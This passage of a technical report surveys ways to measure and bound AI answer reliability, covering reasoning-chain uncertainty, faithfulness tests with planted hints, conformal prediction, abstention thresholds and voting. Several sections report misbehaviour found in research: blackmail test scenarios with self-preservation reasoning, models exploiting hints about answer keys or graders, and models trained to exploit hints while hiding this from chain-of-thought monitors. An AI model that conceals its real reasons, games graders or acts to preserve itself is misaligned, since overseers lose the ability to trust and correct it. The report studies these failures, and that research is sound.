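They compute each measure twice, once for the next token and once for the model's final answer. They then summarise each curve by its average level in the early, middle and late parts of the chain, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. These 30 numbers form the chain's uncertainty trace profile, and a simple classifier uses them to predict whether the answer is right.

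On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.727 and 0.807 for the five models tested. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, it ranged from 0.799 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.519, barely better than guessing, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The researchers note that GSM8K is probably in the models' training data, so the ProntoQA results may be the better guide to unfamiliar questions.

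As a rough illustration, suppose the scores of right and wrong chains follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.80, a threshold that rejects 5 percent of the right answers also rejects about a third of the wrong ones. If 1 percent of all answers were wrong, about 0.7 percent of the accepted ones would still be wrong. However, the first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K, so an operator could stop a doubtful run before it finished.

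By most of the measures, wrong chains were more uncertain throughout. The exception was epistemic uncertainty about the final answer, which was lower when the answer was wrong. The researchers interpret these results to mean that the model takes poorly supported steps towards an answer close to its training data. The paper's abstract and detailed results associate a steeper fall in uncertainty with correct chains, but its discussion associates it with incorrect ones.

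Two chains show how hard it is to read an uncertainty profile by eye. A question about rolling dice asked how much more likely one event was than another. In both chains the model correctly calculated probabilities of 50 and 25 percent, but in one it took their ratio and answered 200 percent, when the correct answer was 25 percent. Its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding text where it settled on the ratio. Yet the largest peaks in both chains came at the opening and at the heading of the final answer, where there was no error.

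All five models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers also discarded chains that never reached an answer, about 10 percent of the chains from two of the models, and these may include some of the hardest cases for the models.

### How much the reasoning varies between runs

That study used greedy decoding and so examined one chain per question. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain is not enough to establish what influenced an answer, because the model could have written many others. Nobody can list them all, but a researcher can keep a chain up to a chosen point, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often each final answer occurs.

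To measure the effect of one sentence, she does this twice, once cutting the chain just before the sentence and once just after it. Imagine that a nurse asks for a child's dose and the model writes, "The patient weighs 12 kg, so the adult dose does not apply." From just before this sentence, 60 of 100 continuations end with the right dose and 40 with the adult dose. From just after it, the counts are 95 and 5. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, expresses the change as a single number:

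0.95 × log₂(0.95 / 0.60) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.40) = 0.48 bits.

A sentence that leaves the counts as they were scores 0.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) used this kind of resampling on two reasoning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. On average, sentences that set out a plan or dealt with doubt affected the final answer more than sentences that did a calculation or recalled a fact. A reviewer with little time might therefore start where the model decides how to approach the question, but a single arithmetic error can still produce a dangerous dose.

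Resampling takes a lot of computation. With 100 continuations from each sentence, a chain of 50 sentences requires 5,000 runs for one prompt. Even then, the estimates are rough, since 5 adult doses in 100 continuations are compatible with a true share of about 2 to 11 percent. Resampling can also underestimate the influence of an idea that the model repeats. If the researcher cuts the sentence about the child's weight and the model makes the same point two lines later, the answers will barely change, even though they may depend on the weight.

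Macar and colleagues used resampling to study test scenarios in which a model acting as an agent may resort to blackmail. They found that sentences about self-preservation, which appeared in some of the chains of thought, had only a small effect on the model's decision, although a reader would naturally take them for the motive.

### Planted hints

The blackmail result concerns faithfulness, because the reason given in the chains of thought had little effect on the outcome. Researchers can't directly observe what determined an answer, so they often test faithfulness by introducing a known influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

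Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, each pointing to the same wrong option. He counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to that option. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. As a second check, a program searched for phrases that suggest acknowledgment, and a panel of three other models decided the cases where it found none.

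| Text added to the prompt | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key shows it is right | 79.4% | 88.4% |

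According to Claude Sonnet 4, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters in use explained little of the difference.

The choice of judge matters almost as much as the choice of model. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 with 68.3 percent according to Claude Sonnet 4, but first with 98.9 percent according to the phrase search. One likely reason is that the phrase search counted any mention of a professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to assess whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion.

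The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged influential hints 39 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 percent. In his test, DeepSeek-R1 did so 74.8 percent of the time. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge applied a broader definition.

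Some of the hints' apparent influence may also have been chance. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, at temperature zero, which does not guarantee repeatable answers on a commercial service. Suppose a model changes its answer on 6 percent of questions when rerun without a hint, and moves to each of the other three options equally often. Then 2 percent of its answers will match the planted option by accident. The models followed the hints in 20 to 45 percent of runs on average, so in that case up to a tenth of the apparent influence could be accidental. A chain of thought would then count as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect on the answer.

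The measured rate of disclosure depends heavily on whether the tester reads the chain of thought or only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint that had influenced them, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A nurse who sees only the final answer would miss most of these disclosures.

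### Edited and removed steps

Testers can plant a hint to see whether the model's reasoning discloses the hint's influence. In other tests, they change the reasoning itself and check whether the answer changes. They may insert a mistake, delete some steps, or cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, they usually conclude that it did not depend on the altered text.

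*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such tests with the verdicts of two experts, who labelled more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. The table gives each test's F1 score on biology questions. This score combines the share of flagged chains that the experts called unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the test flagged, and a perfect test scores 100.

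| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 43.8 | 46.8 | 37.5 | 20.3 |
| Inserting a mistake | 51.6 | 53.8 | 15.4 | 44.4 |
| Removing steps | 37.0 | 20.0 | 13.2 | 66.7 |
| Answering early | 48.3 | 48.0 | 35.7 | 63.2 |
| Another model judges the whole chain | 79.2 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 42.5 |

Removing steps was the best of these tests for Gemini but did worse than guessing for the other three models. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the experts labelled only about 74 chains per model and subject on average.

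The experts could not see what determined the answers either. They looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps or a justification that seemed to come after the decision. A judge that reads the same text will tend to agree with them, which may explain part of its lead. A test that edits the chain measures how the model responds, which can differ from how the text appears to a reader.

Tests that edit a model's reasoning also have problems. If a tester writes "7 × 8 = 54" into the reasoning, the model may notice the error, correct it to 56 and reach its original answer. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the model ignored its reasoning. Edits also give the model reasoning that it might never have produced itself. Macar and colleagues found that hand-made changes had smaller and less stable effects than sentences resampled from the model.

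The difficulty of the question also matters. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed steps into a small Qwen model's reasoning as it decided whether requests for music playlists were safe. They tracked how closely its activations matched a pattern that distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. The disturbance soon faded in easy cases but lasted for many steps in hard ones. This suggests that the model relies on written reasoning mainly when it can't reach the answer without it. However, the researchers had classified cases as hard because altered reasoning worsened the model's decisions, so its lasting effects inside the model are not surprising.

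Repeating the same test can give a different result. In the preprint *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) examined six families of faithfulness detector on almost 15,000 reasoning chains. They attribute more than 80 percent of the detectors' inconsistency to random seeds and less than 20 percent to changes in the material tested. Averaging over several seeds would reduce this noise, but they also prove a limit that averaging would not remove. A test based only on how answers respond to edits cannot distinguish a model that uses its reasoning from one whose reasoning is a by-product if both would respond identically to every edit.

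### From the prompt through the reasoning to the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for a test that doesn't need a new hint or edit for every task. They regard reasoning as faithful if information from the prompt reaches the answer through the chain of thought instead of bypassing it. They set three conditions:

- Sufficiency: the chain alone leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
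- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

To check whether the chain is complete, the researchers hide the prompt from the model while it writes the answer. To check whether the chain is necessary, they hide the chain instead. Suppose a model that sees both gives a dose of 50 mg with probability 0.90. If hiding the prompt lowers this to 0.50, the KL divergence is 0.53 bits, so the chain lacks something the model took from the prompt. If hiding the chain lowers the probability only to 0.88, the divergence is 0.003 bits, so the chain was hardly necessary. As an alternative, the researchers calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the tokens of the prompt and of the chain.

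The researchers tested the measures on two models that had changed their answers because of a hint. Four judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent. The measures of sufficiency and sensitivity agreed with the judges, ranking Qwen as more faithful, while the measure based on hiding the chain gave the opposite ranking. With only two models to rank, a measure that ranked at random would have agreed with the judges half the time, so the agreement is weak support for the sufficiency and sensitivity measures.

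Jia and colleagues also altered reinforcement learning to make models rely more on their chains. In one experiment, they trained a model on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. As ordinary training went on, the model's chains disclosed the hints less and less. When only the chain's tokens directly shaped the parameters during training, about 90 percent of the chains that followed a wrong hint at least implicitly reflected it. This made the influence of wrong hints easier to detect, but the model followed them about as often as before.

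### Unfaithfulness and uncertainty

It would be convenient if uncertainty revealed unfaithful reasoning, since it takes much less work to measure. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, examined this connection step by step. They had a capable language model map which earlier steps logically support each later one, and then defined

unfaithfulness of a step = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

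D₂ measures how strongly the model's prediction of the step depends on the steps that support it, and D₁ measures how strongly the prediction depends on other earlier steps. If D₂ is 1.9 bits and D₁ is 0.1 bits, the unfaithfulness is 0.05.

To test whether the measure detects a hidden influence, they told a model that an expert considered its original answer correct and instructed it not to mention this. The measured unfaithfulness of its final answers rose from 0.031 to 0.050 on one set of mathematics problems and from 0.029 to 0.062 on a harder set, as it should if the measure works.

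Across five models and three sets of questions, less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.33 and 0.80. The relationship was much weaker for steps further from the answer, and in some cases it reversed, with more uncertain steps being more faithful. High uncertainty early in a chain is therefore not evidence of a hidden influence.

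Part of the correlation at the final answer may come from how the measure works. When a model is almost certain of its answer whatever text it is given, hiding some of the text can hardly change the probabilities. Jia and colleagues saw a similar effect in their completeness measure, which varied strongly with the entropy of the answer.

Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right. In their largest model, wrong answers were slightly more faithful than right ones on both sets of mathematics problems, but less faithful on questions that require combining several facts. The relationship looks stronger in FaithCoT-Bench, where experts labeled 52 percent of the chains of thought behind wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23 percent of those behind right answers. But an expert who sees a chain end in a wrong answer may look harder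 for flaws in it.

### Whether to rely on chains of thought

Young describes two positions on using chains of thought to monitor models. Baker and colleagues argue that a chain can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful, because it only has to correlate with the behaviour that matters for safety, not reproduce the model's internal computation. The figures above give this some support, since most chains in Young's test acknowledged the hint.

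Chen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for the opposing position, that a chain can mislead the people who rely on it. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints. The models learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so in less than 2 percent of their chains. A monitor that works well in testing might therefore fail after further training. Shen, Wang and colleagues add that unfaithful chains were harder to detect in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini than in the smaller open models, perhaps because the chains were more plausible. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than before.

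Both positions can be right, because a chain that reveals a problem is much stronger evidence than a chain that doesn't. Suppose one in 1,000 of a service's runs does harm, and a monitor flags 60 percent of the harmful chains and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. More than a third of the flagged runs would be harmful, so they would be well worth reviewing. Among the unflagged runs, the rate of harm would fall only to one in 2,500. If only 2 percent of the harmful chains revealed the problem, that rate would stay at almost one in 1,000.

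### From reasoning measures to a bound

Resampling can show where the risk arises. If c stands for the reasoning up to a certain point, then

q(x) = Σ p(c | x) × q(x, c), summed over all possible c,

where q(x, c) is the probability of harm once the model has written c. Suppose that 2 percent of the chains for a prompt contain the sentence "I will use the adult dose", that half of these end in a harmful answer, and that no others do. Then q(x) is 0.01. A few dozen continuations from that sentence would reveal the danger, and the developer would know what to correct. But the 2 percent has to come from complete runs. If the sentence appeared once in a million runs, an evaluator would need about a million runs to see it even once, and a bound on q(x) would be as hard to establish as before.

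A faithfulness score doesn't measure harm. In FaithCoT-Bench, 189 wrong answers came with reasoning that the experts judged faithful. When a model recommends a wrong dose, faithful reasoning helps a pharmacist find the mistake if she reads it in time, but the dose is just as dangerous.

An evaluator might still try to bound the risk by reading chains instead of checking answers. The bound for a judge that misses some harmful answers, 3/(s × n), applies here too, with s as the share of harmful runs whose chains show a sign of harm. For 10,000 chains without such a sign, Young's figure of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 would give a bound of 0.0004. Chen and colleagues' figure of 39 percent for the same model would give 0.0008, and the 2 percent from their reinforcement learning experiment would give 0.015, almost 40 times the lowest bound. All three shares come from tests with planted hints or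 rewarded exploits, and the share for wrong doses in a hospital could be different.

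## Turning uncertainty scores into guarantees

An uncertainty score reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. The simplest rule is to use the model's answer when its uncertainty is no higher than a chosen threshold, and otherwise to abstain. Abstaining can mean giving no answer or referring the question to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when it is better to reject a case than to risk a mistake.

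### Choosing the threshold

Two numbers describe how well the rule works:

coverage = answers given / questions asked,

selective error = wrong answers given / answers given.

Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and, if the score is informative, also reduces the selective error. Dong and Shinnou measured this trade-off in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), using semantic entropy as the score on factual questions from TriviaQA. They set the threshold on half of the questions, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 14 billion parameters.

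| Target for selective error | Coverage, 3B | Selective error, 3B | Coverage, 14B | Selective error, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 51.7% | 8.6% | 99.9% | 8.8% |
| 15% | 84.5% | 13.6% | 100% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 100% | 16.3% | 100% | 8.8% |

With the 5 percent target, the smaller model would answer 238 of 1,000 questions, get about nine of them wrong and leave 762 for a person. Without a threshold, it would answer all 1,000 and get 163 wrong. These error rates may somewhat understate the true rates, because an answer counted as right if a program rated it similar enough to the reference answer.

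To choose the threshold, Dong and Shinnou calculate an upper confidence limit on the selective error at each candidate and take the highest threshold whose limit is within the target. Suppose 1,000 calibration answers fall below some threshold and 35 of them are wrong. The exact 95 percent limit is about 4.6 percent, which meets a 5 percent target. A simpler formula,

measured error + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2n)),

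gives 7.4 percent, which does not. For the smaller model, the exact limit found no threshold for the 5 percent target in 34 of the 100 splits, and the simpler formula found none in any split. If none of the accepted answers is wrong, the exact limit is the rule of three again, so very strict targets still need millions of checked answers.

The procedure guarantees that, with a chosen probability such as 95 percent, it either finds no threshold or finds one that meets the target. A procedure that rarely finds a threshold can satisfy this guarantee even if most of the thresholds it finds miss the target. For the older model Vicuna-13B and a 5 percent target on a multiple-choice test, the procedure found a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average selective error in those was 5.5 percent. Trying many thresholds also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The proof accounts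 for this by testing each threshold more strictly, but the experiments used a more lenient procedure.

A model may also need to abstain because a question has no answer, but a score for answerability cannot replace a score for correctness. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), rules that used only an answerability score left upper limits on wrong answers of 31 to 47 percent, even for the larger models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The paper therefore requires both scores to pass before a model answers. Developers can instead train a model to abstain on its own, but *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) attributes most of the apparent benefit to better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

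### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, 1 − α, rather than deciding whether to trust a single answer. The split version sets aside some cases with known answers for calibration.

Take a multiple-choice question about drugs, and let an option's score be 1 minus the probability that the model gives it. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the procedure is:

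1. Record the score of the correct option for each of the 99 questions.
2. Sort the scores and take the one ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉, the 90th smallest.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose score is no higher than this value.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If four options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains the first two, and a pharmacist would have to choose between them.

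The set for a new question is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" for this probability too, so "inclusion rate" is clearer here.

The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 99 calibration questions and the new one together would not change their joint distribution. The correct answer's score for the new question is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores, assuming no ties. It is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99 exactly when its own rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. In general the probability is

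⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

It also exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), an upper limit that *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) states as well.

The proof doesn't require a good score. It holds even for random scores, but the sets would be large. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024) points out that making the set as large as possible gives perfect inclusion. The set also becomes that large when α is too small for the number of calibration cases. With 99 cases and α = 0.001, the threshold would be the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every option. Avoiding this with an α of one in a million takes at least 999,999 calibration cases.

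The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. If an evaluator repeated the procedure with many different sets of 99 cases, the inclusion rate would vary around 90 percent with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. She has only one calibration set and doesn't know whether its inclusion rate is above or below 90 percent.

Finally, a high inclusion rate doesn't ensure a low selective error. A hospital might use an answer automatically whenever the set contains only one option. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sets contain one option, and 100 of the 1,000 miss the correct answer. All 100 misses could be among those 300, making a third of the automatic answers wrong even though the guarantee holds.

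### Adapting the method to open-ended text

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling, because no program can score every possible text. They draw one answer at a time, discard it if its quality score is too low or it is too similar to an earlier answer, and stop when confidence in the whole set is high enough. Calibration determines the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence.

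If each sample had an independent 30 percent chance of being acceptable, seven samples would give at least a 90 percent chance of including an acceptable one, because 0.7⁷ is about 0.08. In practice the chance is unknown and differs between prompts, so Quach and colleagues test combinations of thresholds on calibration data, and the method abstains if none passes. They guarantee that, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, at least a share 1 − ε of new prompts get a set of samples that includes an acceptable answer. This is a bound in the sense used so far because it specifies a confidence level and a population.

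Quach and colleagues tested their method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, with at most 20 samples per prompt, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. But a set of seven doses that includes one acceptable dose is of little use to a nurse who can't tell which one it is, so they also developed a way to identify individual sentences that are likely to be correct.

The method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) returns a single answer with its doubtful parts removed. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. Suppose an answer contains three claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and only the second is false. To leave only true claims, the method must remove every claim with a score of 0.7 or less, including the true third claim, so this answer's value is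 0.7. With 25 calibration answers and α = 0.2, the 21st smallest of these values becomes the threshold for new answers. The proof is the same as before.

They applied the method to GPT-4 and checked by hand its answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Only about a quarter of its short biographies were free of false claims. Removing about half of the claims raised that share to about 80 percent. On mathematics problems, removing about a tenth of the claims raised the share by about 15 points. With so few calibration answers, the results varied between random splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

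Removing steps from an argument can leave later steps without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) keeps only claims that are both true and coherent with one another. Removing claims can also make medical advice more dangerous even when everything left is true, for example if the method keeps "give 50 mg" and removes "but not to children".

If the method removes every claim from an answer, the empty answer counts as correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that many answers end up empty at high targets, even when the model had a suitable reference text. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are empty and 10 of the other 60 contain a false claim. The method has met a 90 percent target, but one in six of the non-empty answers is wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of answers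 that are not empty and the accuracy of those answers.

### Averages that hide a bad subgroup

An inclusion rate of 90 percent can mean 99 percent on nine tenths of the traffic and 9 percent on the rest, because

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90.

If the neglected tenth consists of questions about rare diseases, the hospital has almost no protection where it most needs it. It could calibrate separately on 99 questions about rare diseases and get a 90 percent guarantee for questions of that kind. But experts would have to label those questions, and the method helps only with groups identified in advance. Useful guarantees for every prompt are impossible without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues formalised this limit in 2021.

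Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, show how far a subgroup's inclusion rate can diverge from the average. They calibrated a combination of four models on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone, then asked similar questions after showing the models a conversation in which others all gave the same wrong answer. The inclusion rate fell from 90 to 76 percent overall, but from 87 to 47 percent for questions on which the models had been only just confident enough in the correct answer for it to be included. A larger fall was to be expected for these borderline questions, since they are the first to drop out, but a hospital that monitored only the average would still greatly underestimate it.

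### When future cases differ from the calibration cases

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed systems, because users adapt, retrieved sources change, tools create feedback loops and providers update models. The loss can be limited if the size of the change is known. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, use the inequality

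inclusion rate after the change ≥ 1 − α − d,

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new traffic give to any event. If new kinds of prompt replace 5 percent of the traffic, d is at most 0.05, and a 90 percent guarantee becomes at least 85 percent. With α = 0.001, the same change raises the limit on the failure rate from 0.1 to 5.1 percent.

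Users may also change their prompts in response to the rule. If the system refers a nurse's question to the pharmacist, the nurse may reword it until the system answers. If each wording has an independent 4 percent chance of producing a wrong answer that passes the threshold, the chance of at least one such answer after five wordings is 18 percent.

Mahrous and Di Pietro study systems whose operators keep retraining them until the model and the users' reactions reach an equilibrium. They measure the strength of the reaction by L, the most the data can shift, in total variation, per unit of change in the model. In their example, a bank lends to applicants above a cut-off score between 0 and 1. If a loan changes the chance of repayment by 0.1, and no band of scores 0.01 wide contains more than 5 percent of applicants, L is 0.1 × (0.05/0.01) = 0.5.

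When L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times as much for L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no method with a limited amount of data can guarantee useful sets in every such environment. The proof uses two environments in which people's behaviour follows the model's forecast of how often the answer is "yes". In one, the true frequency is always slightly above the forecast, so retraining raises the forecast until nearly every answer is "yes". In the other, it is always slightly below, and nearly every answer ends up "no". Early data from the two environments look almost identical, so the only safe set contains both answers.

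This is a worst case, and a service with a high L might do better. But an operator who wants the guarantee has to know that L is below 1, which would be hard to establish for a chatbot with many kinds of users.

Changing the model can break the guarantee even if the prompts stay the same. Dong and Shinnou's proof assumes a fixed model with fixed sampling settings. When Chen and colleagues calibrated a claim filter on answers from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The later stages of Qwen3-8B's training, described earlier, raised the error rate about tenfold among answers above the same confidence threshold. An operator therefore needs newly labelled answers after an update.

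Guarantees are harder to obtain for agents because each action changes what the model reads next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that applying split conformal prediction separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run. Even if every step had a 90 percent inclusion rate and the steps were independent, all ten steps of a run would succeed only 35 percent of the time. Without independence, a 90 percent guarantee for a ten-step run requires 99 percent at each step. The step-level guarantees are also doubtful, because one unusual action can lead the agent into situations that the calibration data never contained. An operator could restore exchangeability by treating each complete run as one case, provided that the tasks are exchangeable and her rule does not alter the runs, but she would have to label 99 whole runs instead of 99 steps.

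### Relaxing exchangeability

Statisticians have developed methods that tolerate some of these changes. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) summarises three of these methods. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) introduces another, for cases where people alter their inputs in response to the model, and reports that it maintains its inclusion rate where standard methods do not. Each method replaces exchangeability with another requirement.

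| Method | What it does | What it needs in return |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting for a changed mix (2019) | Gives more weight to kinds of prompt that have become more common | The size of each change, and a model that behaves as before on each kind |
| Weighting by similarity (2023) | Gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one | Calibration cases that really are similar |
| Online adjustment (2021) | Changes the threshold after each result | Quick and correct feedback |
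| Strategic conformal prediction (2024) | Allows for the way people alter their inputs | A model of how they do so |
| Calibration at equilibrium (2026) | Calibrates once the model and the users have settled | L below 1, and more data |

Weighting for a changed mix of questions would not have helped in Hu and Su's experiment, because the questions were of the same kind and only the model's response to them had changed. Weighting by similarity can't help with a kind of prompt missing from the calibration data.

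Online adjustment, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes the weakest assumptions about how the data change. After each case it updates the working value of α:

new α = old α + g × (target α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and g is a small step size. With a target of 0.1 and g = 0.01, every miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and every success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one set in ten misses, whatever the prompts are. The guarantee concerns only the long-run average, so a bad week or a neglected subgroup is compatible with it.

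The method also depends on somebody noticing the misses. If the hospital's reviewers recognise only half of them, the true miss rate will settle at 20 percent.

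## Where containment stops limiting the risk

When a guarantee about a model's answers fails, the operator still has containment: measures outside the model that limit the harm its outputs can do. The risk that remains after all of them is the residual risk. For a service that receives N prompts,

expected loss = N × average q(x) × m × severity,

where m is the share of harmful outputs that get past every safeguard, and severity is the average damage done by those that do.

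Voting among several answers is meant to lower q(x). Output filters and human reviewers lower m, and limits on permissions and network access cap the severity. A low m can't replace a bound on q(x), because a filter that stops 95 percent of harmful outputs divides their rate by 20, but the resulting rate is still unknown if the original rate is unknown.

### Voting among repeated answers

In self-consistency, a program asks the model the same question several times and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with an independent probability p. A majority of five is then right with probability

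p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

This is 84 percent for p = 0.7 but only 16 percent for p = 0.3. With 41 samples, the figures are above 99 percent and below 1 percent. Voting therefore removes random error on questions where the model is more likely to give the right answer, but makes a wrong answer almost certain where the model is more likely to give that one.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one wins a vote among repeated samples if it is the most common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this can happen even when each sample has only a p = 0.3 probability of being right, if the wrong answers scatter. Of 40 samples, about 12 would be right, and if the other 28 were spread over 20 different numbers, no wrong answer would get as many votes. The guide cites an early success in which 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school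 mathematics from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), gains like this depend on different samples going wrong in different places, and they disappear when the errors are perfectly correlated.

On harder questions, the errors often coincide. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. But average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. Many of the losses must be small, since a question counts as a loss even if voting only lowers its accuracy from 2 percent to zero. Both models also score not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing,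 so stronger models may lose accuracy on far fewer questions.

Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. On the questions with the most agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5 percent of the time and Llama's 28.6 percent. An operator who rejected answers with low agreement would have accepted these first. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that voting turned a correct greedy answer into a wrong one on 3 to 10.5 percent of prompts for small models. In one combination of model and test, voting made more answers wrong than it corrected.

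Models that write a chain of thought make fewer errors, but their errors match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, leaving the parameters unchanged. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model matched 30 percent of the time without reasoning and 49 percent of the time with it. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons of this kind.

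Reasoning also made voting less necessary. On average, the share of problems that fewer than half of the samples got right fell from 37 to 14 percent. On the mathematics problems, the two effects roughly cancelled, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning. Althoubi tried seven schemes that gave more weight to confident answers, on eight models and five sets of questions, and none reliably beat a plain majority.

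### Voting across different models

An operator can also poll several models, hoping that they don't make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from different companies. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

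Majority voting would help an operator who doesn't know which of the 15 models is best, but hurt one who does. The models averaged about 75 percent, and the vote beat 11 of them. The researchers' conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore broader than their figures support. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports a similar result for competition mathematics. Letting a second model overrule the vote could improve a weaker model, but the comparisons did not show any advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

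*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on a much larger scale. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

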